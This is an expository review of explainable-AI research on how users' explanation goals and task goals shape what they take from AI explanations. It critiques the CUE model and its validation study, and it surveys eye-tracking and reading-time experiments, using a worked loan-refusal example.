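# How explanation goals and task goals shape what users take from an AI explanation

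## What explanation goals and task goals are

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. An AI explanation is the information a user sees to help them understand an output. For example, a doctor may get a diagnosis with a scan that shows the suspicious region in red, and a bank clerk may get a credit score with a list of the figures that lowered it.

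When people look at an AI explanation, some of their goals concern the explanation itself, such as finding out whether the prediction is right, and others concern the job they are doing, such as finishing quickly. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) calls these explanation goals and task goals. It includes both in CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), a model of how a person gets from looking at an explanation to understanding it, in which goals steer attention. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) had already argued that what counts as an explanation depends on the user's needs, knowledge and especially goals, and its list of users' questions included effort as well as understanding.

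### One refused loan in five forms

Loan decisions are a common example in this literature, and one invented application can illustrate all the main forms of explanation. The applicant earns $45,000 a year, owes $18,000 and has made two late payments. The bank's model calculates a score from these facts and the applicant's years in the same job. It recommends refusal when the score is below zero, and this applicant's score is −0.2.

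| Form | The refusal in that form | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A scan of the applicant's payslip with the gross pay in red | Where on the page the influence lay |
| Weights | Typical applicant 1.1; income −0.6; late payments −0.5; debt −0.4; years in job +0.2 | Which attributes counted most, and whether each counted for or against |
| Rules | If income is below $50,000, debt is at least $18,000 and there are two or more late payments, then refuse | Conditions that lead to refusal |
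| Counterfactual | With an income of $50,000, the model would have recommended approval | A change that reverses the result |
| Written reason | Your income is low for this loan and your payment record is weak | Whatever the text mentions |

The heatmap fits this case least well. Heatmaps are mostly used for images, where they highlight the parts of a picture that led to a classification, so a bank would use one only if its model read scanned documents.

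The weights in the table add up to the score: 1.1 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. SHAP, a widely used method, produces additive contributions like these for a single decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) showed them to participants in a loan study as purple bars for rejection and green bars for approval, with longer bars for larger contributions. Other weights explanations describe the whole model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave users one factor per attribute, to multiply by the attribute's value in each case. Such factors can help a user who wants to change the outcome. If the factor for income is 0.04 per $1,000, the user can work out that another $5,000 closes the gap of 0.2, which they couldn't do from a contribution of −0.6 alone. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that weights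 do not show users how to change a decision, although they also found that some of the 24 students in their think-aloud study did this calculation in reverse.

Decision trees and single if-then rules are easy to confuse, but a tree also shows what happens when a condition fails, while a single rule covers only cases that meet its conditions. Cau and Spano generated single rules with Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer (they required at least 95 percent). An applicant who earns $51,000 falls outside the rule in the table, so the rule doesn't show what the model would do with her application. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how legal experts judge explanations, used a method that supplies this missing information by pairing the rule behind the decision with a second rule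 for the opposite outcome.

A refused application usually has several counterfactuals. In the invented case, one fewer late payment or $4,000 less debt would also have been enough. Some counterfactual explanations also include advice. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes a loan applicant called Judith, whose credit rating is F. One explanation is that she would have got the loan with a C. Another adds that she could reach a C in six months by setting up automatic deductions for her card payments.

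Written reasons vary the most because prose can include any kind of information. In a scenario from *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a retired 67-year-old woman learns that a bank refused her loan because of her credit score and financial history. She asks the bank's chatbot whether her age or retirement also affected the decision.

Readers do not always notice which questions a form of explanation can answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine lay people several explanations of one credit application, one at a time, and asked them the same questions about each. Participants generally understood what each explanation contained. But seven also took the attributes in the counterfactual to be the most important ones for the original decision, and four inferred from the weights which way the score would move if an attribute increased.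 Neither inference is valid. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common such mistakes are, but they do show how they happen: people with a question tend to take an answer from whatever explanation they are shown.

### The two kinds of goal

Labarta and colleagues define explanation goals as a person's purposes for the explanation itself, such as evaluating the accuracy of a model's prediction or improving the model's performance. Task goals are the outcomes the person wants from completing the task, such as spending little time or effort on it.

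*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "task" differently from CUE. It sorts people's needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. One of these tasks is to assess how reliable a given prediction is, which is an explanation goal in CUE's terms.

Suresh and colleagues' framework is useful here because it separates what people need from the role they hold. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, attached needs to roles: the loan officer wants to validate the model's recommendation, the refused applicant wants to know what to change, and the bank executive wants assurance about the model as a whole. Suresh and colleagues object to such schemes because people in different roles can have the same need, and one person's needs change over time. A loan officer may check a refusal in the morning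 and have to advise the applicant in the afternoon.

Suppose one loan officer wants to verify the refusal and another wants to tell the applicant what to change. The verifying officer needs the weights or the rule behind the decision to compare with the file. The officer can then check whether the income behind the −0.6 matches the payslip, and whether two late payments should count almost as much as a low income. Arya and colleagues suggest that an officer in this position also look at similar past applicants. The counterfactual helps less because it gives a change without showing what else counted.

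The advising officer mainly needs the counterfactual, especially which attribute to change and what value it has to reach. The weights could mislead the officer, because income has the largest negative weight, yet the applicant may find it far easier to clear $4,000 of debt than to get a raise. Similar cases would not help much either. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) argues that comparing a refused loan applicant with another refused person may help a developer validate the model but gives the applicant little to act on.

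The number of files an officer has to finish affects how much of each explanation the officer reads, but not whether the officer wants to verify or advise. With one file to finish by the end of the day, the verifying officer can go through every weight and look up the documents behind it. With forty, the same officer would probably look at the largest one or two weights in each file and stop only where something seemed odd. The advising officer with one file can compare several counterfactuals and consider which of them the applicant could manage. With forty, this officer might just copy the first counterfactual into the letter.

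The two kinds of goal vary independently in the sense that either can change while the other stays the same. The example is constructed, and experiments are needed to show how real users behave. The goals may still affect each other. In a study with 340 participants, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people did worse at changing an input to alter the AI's answer than at predicting the answer, so advising may take more effort than verifying for the same quality of work. The size of the pile also doesn't determine the officer's goal, since an officer with forty files may still care more about getting them right than about going home on time. And one person can hold several goals at once, or switch goals halfway through, which Labarta and colleagues admit their model does not handle well.

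### Two meanings of accuracy

CUE gives evaluating the accuracy of a prediction as an example of an explanation goal, but its table of influencing factors also lists "speed vs. accuracy" under task goals. That entry is about how to achieve understanding, but its wording doesn't make clear whether "accuracy" refers to the user's understanding or to their finished work.

The loan study by Cau and Spano, which had 288 participants, shows why the difference matters. The model was right on about 83 percent of its test cases, and on five of the eight applications that participants judged in the main session. Cau and Spano measured participants' accuracy separately, by whether each decision to accept or reject an application matched the true outcome, and correct decisions earned a bonus. A participant who wanted the bonus had accuracy as a task goal. She could pursue it by using the explanation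 to check the model, which would give her an explanation goal as well, or she could ignore the model and judge from the applicant's details.

From here on, accuracy as a task goal means the accuracy of the user's own finished work. Finding out whether the model is right is an explanation goal.

### What the designer wants

Whoever provides an explanation also has goals, which are separate from the user's explanation goals and task goals. A bank, for example, may want its customers to trust the system or to stop disputing refusals. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), persuasion could matter more than whether the answer is true in a system built to win trust.

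Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation share an interest from those in which they do not. Developers debugging a model together share an interest, but a bank and a refused applicant often don't, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest a decision the bank would like to uphold. Bordt and colleagues add that the usual methods leave the provider considerable choice, since one decision admits many different explanations. The bank in the invented case could truthfully send the counterfactual about income and leave out the one about debt. State and colleagues recognised this problem in their own loan scenario and assumed that the bank was not manipulating its explanations.

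Trust is easy to misclassify because both users and designers have an interest in it. An officer who wants to find out whether the model deserves trust has an explanation goal, whereas a bank that wants the officer to trust the model has a designer's purpose. An explanation that serves the bank may leave the officer worse informed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly treats persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation.

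### Overreliance and faithfulness

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system. Overreliance is a behaviour, and it can result from a slip or a wish to avoid responsibility as well as from too much trust. If three of the forty refusals are mistaken and an officer signs them all unread, the officer has overrelied on the AI in those three cases. The other 37 signatures are not overreliance, even though the officer took no more care over them. Researchers can therefore measure overreliance only on cases where they know the right answer.

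A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns against confusing the two. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong. Suppose the applicant earns $54,000 but the model received the figure as $45,000. A faithful weights explanation would show the large deduction for income, and the verifying officer could trace the error from there. A plausible but unfaithful one might emphasize the late payments, which are real, and the officer would have no reason to look further.

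The problem is sharpest when a language model explains its own answers, because the explanation can be fluent without being faithful. Such explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which other models predicted a language model's behavior with and without its explanations. For the best language models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) presents a more skeptical view, partly because the same input can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next.

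One can check a counterfactual directly by making the change the model proposes and seeing whether its decision flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applied this check and found that larger models more often proposed changes that flipped their decisions. Prompting the models with rationales brought their proposals closer to the evidence people would cite, but made them less faithful.

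## The CUE model of understanding an explanation

CUE treats an AI explanation as a kind of data graphic. Most of its parts, including the idea that goals direct attention, come from psychologists' research on how people read graphs. Labarta and colleagues added the parts about the machine learning model behind the explanation and the qualities that make an explanation easy or hard to understand.

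### From graphs to AI explanations

*A Theory of Graph Comprehension* (1990), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, describes what a person does mentally when reading a graph. His main example is a bar graph of the price of "graphium", an invented metal, from January to June. The reader first forms a visual description, a mental record of the parts of the picture and their properties, such as a very tall bar third from the left. The reader then matches this description to a graph schema, which is knowledge of how that type of graph works. The schema for bar graphs includes the rule that a bar's height stands for an amount. The reader uses the description and the schema to arrive at what Pinker calls a conceptual message, for instance that the price was very high in March.

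Often the reader wants something specific, such as the price in April. Pinker calls this a conceptual question and writes it as an entry with a gap, roughly "month April, price unknown". The reader first searches what they have already taken in and goes back to the graph only if the answer is missing. Such searches are common because short-term memory holds four to nine elements, by Pinker's estimate, so a first impression contains only a fraction of what a graph shows.

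Freedman and Shah (2002), in *Toward a Model of Knowledge-Based Graph Comprehension*, gave more weight to what the reader already knows. In their model, prior knowledge guides how people group a graph's visual features into chunks. This includes knowledge of the graph's subject and skill in reading graphs. Fox (2023), in *Theories and Models in Graph Comprehension*, traces the model to earlier work by Patricia Carpenter and Priti Shah, who recorded people's eye movements while they described graphs and answered questions about them. Participants identified a chunk, drew inferences from it, and repeated the process with other chunks until they had completed the task.

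Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, adapted these theories into one diagram that also covers maps and technical drawings. In her account, people encode only the features of a display that they attend to. Their attention may follow their goals and expectations or whatever stands out, so a striking but irrelevant feature can make them miss the one that matters.

CUE adapts the version in *PREVis* (Cabouat, He and colleagues, 2024), which presents a questionnaire on how readable people find a data graphic. The *PREVis* diagram already shows goals feeding into attention. The viewer encodes the visual features into an internal representation of the display, then infers a representation of the referent (what the graphic is about). The diagram shows visualization knowledge and domain knowledge as separate elements.

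CUE keeps all of this but changes the start and the end. An explanation algorithm now produces the content of the display, and the display refers to the AI model's inference instead of data such as prices or temperatures. Labarta and colleagues also divided goals into explanation goals and task goals, and paired each stage of understanding with a property of the explanation.

The CUE model's treatment of understandability fits poorly with its source, the account of readability by Cabouat and colleagues. They hold that readability depends on the reader and the situation as well as the graphic, and that measures of it should account for the reader's abilities and goals. Labarta and colleagues call understandability an inherent property of the explanation, yet they add that goals and prior knowledge influence it. If a change of goal can make the same heatmap easier or harder to understand, understandability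 is not inherent in the heatmap.

CUE's basis in Pinker's theory of graph comprehension makes it plausible, but is weak evidence that it is true of AI explanations. According to Fox, Pinker's theory applied general ideas about vision, memory and attention to graphs and did not grow out of long experimentation with them. Explanations also require more of the reader, because a graph of prices shows the prices themselves, while the viewer of a heatmap has to work out something about an AI model that nobody can see.

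### The steps, with a heatmap of a tench

Labarta and colleagues illustrate CUE with a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The photograph comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. A classifier correctly labels it "tench" with high confidence. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces an output back through the layers of a neural network, then scores each part of the image for its contribution to that label.

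**Display.** Software turns the scores into colours and lays them out as a heatmap. The designer's choice of colours and contrast can make the same scores look very different. For a written explanation, the designer's choices would include the font size.

**Goals and attention.** The viewer has an explanation goal, such as finding out why the model answered "tench", and task goals, such as spending little time. In CUE, these goals direct the viewer's attention to particular features of the display. The tench example does not illustrate this well, because the viewer looks at the most prominent red region, a large patch in the middle of the picture that would attract almost anyone. By Hegarty's distinction, salience alone could explain this. A clearer example would be a developer who suspects that the classifier relies on backgrounds and so skips the red patch to inspect the water around the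 fish.

In the perception stage, the viewer makes out the red region and its edges. Legibility, which is how clearly a person can perceive the components of the explanation, supports this stage.

During **comprehension**, the viewer forms an internal representation of what the heatmap contains. The matching property is readability, which is how easily a person can process the content after perceiving it. The viewer needs visualization knowledge at this stage to understand that red marks regions that contributed to the label. Someone who took red for a warning would misread the heatmap even if they saw it clearly.

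**Interpretation.** Finally, the viewer connects the red region to the model and concludes, say, that it recognised the fish by its body. Interpretability is the degree to which the explanation supports this reasoning. Interpretation draws on domain knowledge, which in CUE covers the explanation method, the model and the data as well as the subject. An angler and a machine learning engineer would each have only part of this knowledge. Suppose the red region covered a pair of hands holding the fish. The angler would see nothing strange in the photograph, but an engineer who knew that many training pictures showed anglers with their catch would suspect that the model had learned to identify the fish by the hands holding it.

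The examples that Labarta and colleagues give of good and poor explanations show how they separate the three properties.

| Stage in the viewer | Property of the explanation | Good example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Legibility | A heatmap in strongly contrasting colours with sharp boundaries | A heatmap in overlapping pastels, such as yellow on white |
| Comprehension | Readability | A decision tree with at most five layers | A decision tree with more than 20 nested branches |
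| Interpretation | Interpretability | A statement that income was $5,000 below the threshold for a loan | A statement that the output reflects patterns in the input |

An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. The vague statement in the last row is legible and easy to read, but it gives the reader nothing to reason with.

Even for ordinary graphs, it is still unclear how much visualization knowledge matters. In *A case to study the relationship between data visualization readability and visualization literacy*, which is a position paper, Cabouat, He and colleagues (2024) found only one study that compared people's scores on a visualization test with how well they read graphs outside it. Among its 29 participants, higher scorers were more consistent but no more accurate. Cabouat and colleagues suspect this is partly because the tests combine different skills into one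 total and use unusually tidy graphs.

### The study of March 2025

Labarta and colleagues evaluated CUE by varying one aspect of the display, its colours. Between 6 and 14 March 2025, they recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness.

Each participant saw 16 pairs of an image and a heatmap. All of a participant's heatmaps came from one of three common explanation methods, LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. The heatmaps came in three colour maps, which are rules for turning scores into colours. BWR (blue, white, red) and Coolwarm are common colour maps that are not optimised for accessibility, and Cividis is meant for people with colour vision deficiency. For every pair, participants judged whether the AI's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

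Participants' judgements were correct 51.4 percent of the time, close to guessing, and Labarta and colleagues report no significant difference between the colour maps. Recall was 0.696 and specificity 0.332. If "correct" counts as the positive answer, participants accepted about 70 percent of the predictions that were right and 67 percent of those that were wrong. They could hardly tell the two apart, yet their average confidence was 73 percent. Inexperience does not obviously explain this, since 58 percent described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced.

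Participants with impaired vision were about as accurate as the others, but they reported lower confidence (r = 0.304), more effort (r = 0.349) and less efficiency (r = 0.297). Here r is the rank-biserial correlation. If each participant with impaired vision were paired with every participant without it, an r of 0.304 would mean that the participant without impaired vision reported more confidence in about 65 percent of the pairs, leaving ties aside.

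Cividis, the accessible colour map, did not close these gaps. Its efficiency gap was 0.524, larger than with BWR (0.254) but smaller than with Coolwarm (0.690), both ordinary colour maps.

### Does the study validate CUE?

Labarta and colleagues claim much more than their data support when they conclude that the results validate CUE's sequence of stages. They think impaired users had trouble perceiving the heatmaps, and that this trouble carried over into the comprehension stage and lowered their confidence there.

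All participants had the same explanation goal, which was to decide whether a prediction was correct. The study did not vary task goals either, for example by rewarding some people for speed and others for accuracy. The results could therefore have been the same even if goals had no influence on attention. The study assumed that influence, which is the part of CUE most relevant to goals, and did not test it.

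The evidence about the display is also indirect. The tests in the paper's results table compare impaired with unimpaired participants within each colour map, but testing whether colours affect understanding would require comparing ratings between colour maps. The tests show that people with impaired vision find heatmaps more demanding, which might be true of most pictures on a screen. The gap between the two groups does vary by colour map, but comparing these gaps is less reliable than it looks. The table lists all 455 participants for every colour map, yet the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are far too large for effects of that size in so many people and would fit a sample about a quarter as big.

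Another difficulty is that a single question represents each stage: effort for perception, confidence for comprehension, and the judgement about the prediction for interpretation (efficiency counts towards both perception and comprehension). But a person can struggle or lose confidence at any stage. CUE's definition of readability includes the effort needed to make sense of an explanation, so a high effort rating could just as well indicate a problem with comprehension. Cabouat and colleagues needed 11 statements in four groups to measure perceived readability alone, and they concluded that no single measure could capture it.

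The accuracy results don't show whether interpretation builds on perception and comprehension. If it does, we would expect people who struggle with both to interpret the heatmaps less well. Impaired participants did no worse than the others, which Labarta and colleagues take to mean that the outcome of the task was decoupled from the earlier difficulties. A simpler explanation is that the participants without impairments were also close to guessing, so accuracy had almost no room to fall.

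The heatmaps may have been poor evidence for answering the question. A heatmap that highlights the body of a fish looks much the same whether the model has named the right species or a similar one. Labarta and colleagues mention the task, the format and the explanation methods as possible reasons for the low accuracy, and acknowledge that they did not separate understandability from faithfulness. They also note that the tasks were short, that colour was the only visual feature they changed, and that the impaired group was mixed.

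The finding about accessibility is still useful. People with impaired vision reported more difficulty with heatmaps even when they performed as well as others, and a colour map designed for them did not noticeably help. Accepting this finding doesn't require accepting CUE, since it is consistent with almost any account of how people read pictures.

### What CUE assumes about the user

Labarta and colleagues state several assumptions of CUE that may fail in practice. One is that a user's goals are clear and stable. Another is that people move in order from perception through comprehension to interpretation, when they may go back and forth or just guess. The model also covers static explanations, so it may not suit interfaces that let the user explore.

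CUE's assumption of a fixed order is odd given the work it draws on. Carpenter and Shah's participants worked in cycles, and Pinker's reader can return to the graph to answer a new question. Fox warns against reading Pinker's diagram as a single linear pass, since it shows one turn of a loop. *Pondering the reading of visual representations* (Cabouat, He and colleagues, 2023), which Labarta and colleagues cite, likewise proposes two-way links between seeing and understanding. For example, recognising a word on a map can help a person identify a nearby dot as a city. Similarly, an engineer viewing the tench heatmap who began to suspect the hands would look again at a part of the picture she had ignored.

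The older models also included interaction. Hegarty describes viewers who zoom, rotate or annotate a display and so change what they have to understand. The diagram in *PREVis* includes interaction with the display, although the questionnaire covers only static graphics. This omission matters more for AI explanations than for printed graphs, because a user who can ask a chatbot follow-up questions largely decides what the next explanation will contain.

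### Do goals act only through attention?

In CUE's diagram, goals affect understanding only through attention. In Pinker's theory, they also affect it through memory. A reader with a conceptual question first searches what they already have in mind, and may find the answer without looking at the graph again. Suppose a loan officer has just read the weights for a refused application, and the applicant asks which factor counted most. The officer can answer from memory, so her new goal changes what she takes from the explanation without changing what she looked at.

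The viewer's goals lost this wider role as the theories became simpler. Hegarty mentions them chiefly as something that can direct attention, and CUE adopted that arrangement through the diagram in *PREVis*. Other theories based on Pinker's kept the conceptual question separate from top-down attention. Padilla's *A Case for Cognitive Models in Visualization Research* reprints a diagram that shows the two as separate elements and adds working memory and decision making to Pinker's model.

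Goals also seem to affect interpretation directly. Labarta and colleagues give the statement that an applicant's income was $5,000 too low as a good example of interpretability. But even if both loan officers read every word, it would help the advising officer more than the verifying one, because they would need to infer different things from it.

Task goals fit the diagram even less well. Someone in a hurry may look at the same red region as everyone else but stop reading sooner, reason less, or guess. As Fox describes the cycles that Carpenter and Shah observed, the task goal determines when reading ends.

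However, Labarta and colleagues describe a broader role for goals in their text than in their diagram. They write that goals, together with the display and the user's knowledge, shape how people perceive, comprehend and interpret an explanation. Fox's advice not to assume that a diagram represents a whole theory applies here. One could also defend the diagram by defining attention broadly enough to include keeping a fact in mind and deciding when to stop, but then almost any effect of a goal would count as an effect on attention, and the claim would rule out very little.

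An experiment could test whether goals affect what people conclude from an explanation apart from what they attend to while reading it. Researchers could show everyone the same short explanation, check that they can all repeat its contents, and only then ask half to verify the prediction and half to change it. If the two groups drew different conclusions from the same remembered facts, attention during reading could not explain the effect of their goals.

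## How goals direct attention to parts of an explanation

Hegarty noted that attention can follow the viewer's goals, as CUE claims, or whatever stands out on the display. Matzen, Haass and colleagues call these top-down and bottom-up attention in *Patterns of Attention*. Bottom-up attention responds to physical properties of the picture, such as colour and contrast. A single red bar among grey ones will catch almost anyone's eye, but a loan officer who wants to check an applicant's income will look for the word "income" even in small grey type.

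The salience of a part of a picture is how much it stands out. Researchers estimate it with salience models, programs that predict which regions of an image will attract the eye. A widely used one, by Laurent Itti and colleagues, scores each point by how much it differs from its surroundings in brightness, colour and orientation. AI researchers also call heatmaps "saliency maps", but in that term "saliency" means importance for the model, not how much something attracts a person's eye.

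People look at text, for example, even though it doesn't stand out and salience models tend to give it low scores. When Matzen and colleagues analysed the gaze of people trying to memorise 35 charts, about 60 percent of fixations (the pauses between eye movements) fell on regions containing text and 30 percent on the plotted data. A vertical axis was among the first three regions people looked at in 81 percent of viewings if it contained words, but in only 13 percent if it didn't. Most AI explanations include words, so this habit probably matters for them too.

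### What gaze can show about thought

An eye tracker records where a person's gaze pauses, for how long and in what order. These records are direct evidence of visual attention, but Schnizer (2026), in *From Scores to Strategies*, cautions that they don't unambiguously reveal what people think or intend. People look longer at things that matter to their task and also at things they find hard to process. An officer who looks at "late payments −0.5" for four seconds may be comparing the figure with the file, or may not understand the minus sign.

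Short looks are ambiguous as well. People in the memory study spent little time looking at axes that had only numbers, possibly because they could take in such an axis at a glance. Schnizer therefore recommends interpreting gaze together with other evidence about how people read. Many online studies record only the time between when an explanation appears and when the user decides. That is weaker evidence than gaze, since the user may have spent the time thinking or looking at another part of the screen.

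### Changing the task on charts and maps

The cleanest test keeps the picture the same and changes only the instruction. Matzen, Haass and colleagues (2017) did this in *Modeling Human Comprehension of Data Visualizations*, with 30 people and 32 scatterplots of 100 points each. Participants had to describe the overall trend in one half of the experiment and the outliers, the two or four points far from the rest, in the other. Each person saw a given plot only once, but across participants every plot appeared with both instructions.

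Participants looked proportionally more at the outliers when describing outliers, and more at the main band of points when describing the trend. They also made more fixations per plot in the outlier task (22.8 against 19.9) and shorter ones (280 milliseconds against 325), as one might expect of people searching for scattered points. The plots and participants were the same in both tasks, so salience can't explain the difference. These results are preliminary, but they are good evidence that a goal can affect where people look. Even so, participants got the number of outliers wrong in 220 of 398 trials, nearly always because they had missed some.

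Polatsek, Waldner and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring visual attention and saliency modeling for task-based visual analysis*, compared the influence of task and salience on visual attention. They showed 47 students 30 charts from news media and infographics. Before each chart, the student read one of three types of question. For a chart of organ donation, the student might have to find Brazil's number of donors, the country with 25 donors per million people, or the country with the fewest. The question then disappeared, so the student had to remember it while looking at the chart. For comparison, Polatsek and colleagues used gaze data from an earlier experiment in which other people had ten seconds to memorise the same charts.

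They then tested how well 12 salience models and the gaze of other viewers with the same task each predicted where people looked. One of their measures rescales each prediction to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the chart, then averages the scores at the points where people looked. A result of 0 is no better than chance. The table compares Itti's model with the newer Data Visualization Saliency (DVS) model, which Matzen's group built for charts by adding text as a feature to a version of Itti's model.

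| Viewer's task | Itti's model | DVS | Other viewers with the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value of a given item | 0.66 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Find items that meet a condition | 0.66 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Find the highest or lowest item | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.93 |
| Memorise the chart | 0.67 | 1.06 | 1.50 |

In a study by Polatsek and colleagues, people looked at visualizations with a question to answer. The gaze of other viewers with the same kind of question predicted where they looked more than twice as well as DVS, the best of the 12 saliency models on this measure. People also didn't find the item they needed much faster when it was more salient. The researchers conclude that salience has a negligible influence on gaze in such tasks, and Cabouat and colleagues cite the study as evidence that gaze follows the task more closely than it follows salience.

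That conclusion is a little too strong. Viewers with the same question are also looking at the same chart, so their agreement partly reflects anything that stands out to people but gets a low score from the models. In one chart of earthquakes, for example, Itti's model gave the highlighted bar a low score because its bright colour was close to the background's. Itti's model also did equally poorly in all four tasks. Only DVS did clearly better for memorising, likely because it emphasises text, while people with a question looked more at the data and probably read only the labels they needed. The memorisers were also different people and had a fixed time limit. The study still shows that a model of what stands out poorly predicts where people look once they have a question.

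A viewer's knowledge also directs attention. Hegarty, Canham and Fabrikant (2010), in *Thinking About the Weather*, ran three experiments in which people drew inferences from weather maps before and after a lesson in the relevant meteorology. Some maps made the information needed for the task more salient, and others emphasised irrelevant information. Salience made no difference to accuracy before the lesson, but afterwards participants did better with maps that made the relevant information stand out. Hegarty and colleagues concluded that the task and the viewer's knowledge mainly determined where people looked, and that good design also helped them process what they were looking at. The experiments varied knowledge and map design but not the viewer's goal, so they are stronger evidence for top-down attention in general than for CUE's specific claim about goals.

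Research on print advertisements, which mix pictures and text as many AI explanations do, comes closer to supporting that claim. According to a review that Matzen and colleagues summarise, people who want to learn about a product or choose one to buy look at an advertisement's text earlier and spend about 70 percent of their viewing time on it. People judging whether the advertisement is likeable or effective prefer to look at the pictures.

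### From charts to AI explanations

A question about a chart often indicates where to look. Someone who wants Brazil's figure will look for the label "Brazil". An explanation goal can be just as specific, as when an officer advising a refused applicant looks for the attribute that the counterfactual changes. But if the officer wants to check whether the prediction is right, that goal doesn't single out any part of the explanation, and the officer may have to look at every attribute to find the one that is wrong. So we should expect some explanation goals to affect gaze much more than others.

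Even people with the same assignment may need to look for different things. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, found mixed results among studies that gave participants the same assignment. When people had to predict whether the AI would be right, heatmaps helped in two studies, made no difference in two others, and helped only with the AI's wrong answers in a fifth. In several other studies, participants had to predict the AI's output. To do this, they had to detect a bias in one study, work out how the AI told very similar categories apart in another, and understand why it kept misclassifying certain images in a third. The review compared how well people performed, not where they looked, but someone looking for a bias would probably inspect different parts of a picture than someone comparing two species of bird.

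### Reading times when the AI agrees

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare explanation formats but found that many participants had barely read the explanations. They then reanalysed the data to find out why.

Participants had to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra support. Each participant judged 15 students, using a table of grades, credits, family background and finances. They made a first prediction on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. The analysis included 283 people, of whom 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw the table with the influential entries highlighted in red and green, 74 read a written explanation, and 63 saw a bar chart. All three types of explanation showed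 how much each attribute had influenced the suggestion.

In 44.8 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before making their final choice, and the median was 5.9 seconds. In the second round of the study, which tested the text and the bar chart, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. That answer contradicted both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who saw this explanation and passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent did not follow the instruction.

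The instruction appeared only in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed with them. The figure therefore indicates only how often people skip the details of an explanation that supports what they already think. Some participants may have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

Participants took about 54% as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people with no reason to question the AI's suggestion are less interested in how the AI produced it. In CUE's terms, disagreement might give users an explanation goal that they didn't have before.

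That is plausible, but the times alone don't establish it. The estimate of 0.54 comes from a statistical model that includes the participants who saw no explanation, and the effect of agreement did not differ notably between formats. So part of the extra time after a disagreement probably went into reconsidering the case. Disagreement is also surprising, and surprise could hold attention without changing what the user wants. Spillner and colleagues did not measure or vary goals, and they did not track gaze.

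Participants who made their final choice within two seconds were right in 75.1 percent of cases, compared with 66.8 percent for those who took more than 20 seconds, so the short times were not simply a sign of carelessness. Perhaps people hesitated over harder cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before the AI's advice to 72.3 percent after it, which is no better than the 73 percent they would have achieved by always following the AI.

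Longer reading didn't reliably lead to better judgement either. Compared with no explanation, people took about 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. Much of this was probably the time it takes to read a paragraph. The text and the bar chart also made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. But the text did little to help participants with no experience of AI tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, those who read the text switched in 76.7 percent of cases where the AI was right and 73.3 percent where it was wrong.

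### How an explanation redirects gaze

Eye tracking can show details of how people use an AI system that reading times miss. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off instead of an early shift. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggestions. Every participant used one version without explanations and one that added a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", in grey type under each suggestion.

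With explanations, the median share of viewing time on the AI's advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 percent, while the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 percent. The share on a list of rule violations did not change reliably. Participants had the same job in both versions, so the explanations redirected their attention. The explanations were in grey type, which fits the earlier finding that people look at text even when it doesn't stand out.

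Because the shares add up to a whole, time spent reading the added reasons lowers the share for everything else. The average time on the shift plan did fall, from 124 to 104 seconds, but with only 16 people this difference was not reliable. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but the same gaze pattern would appear if the explanations distracted planners from checks they should have made. Acceptance rates don't help decide between these readings, because participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions in both versions (4.4 and 4.5 out of six).

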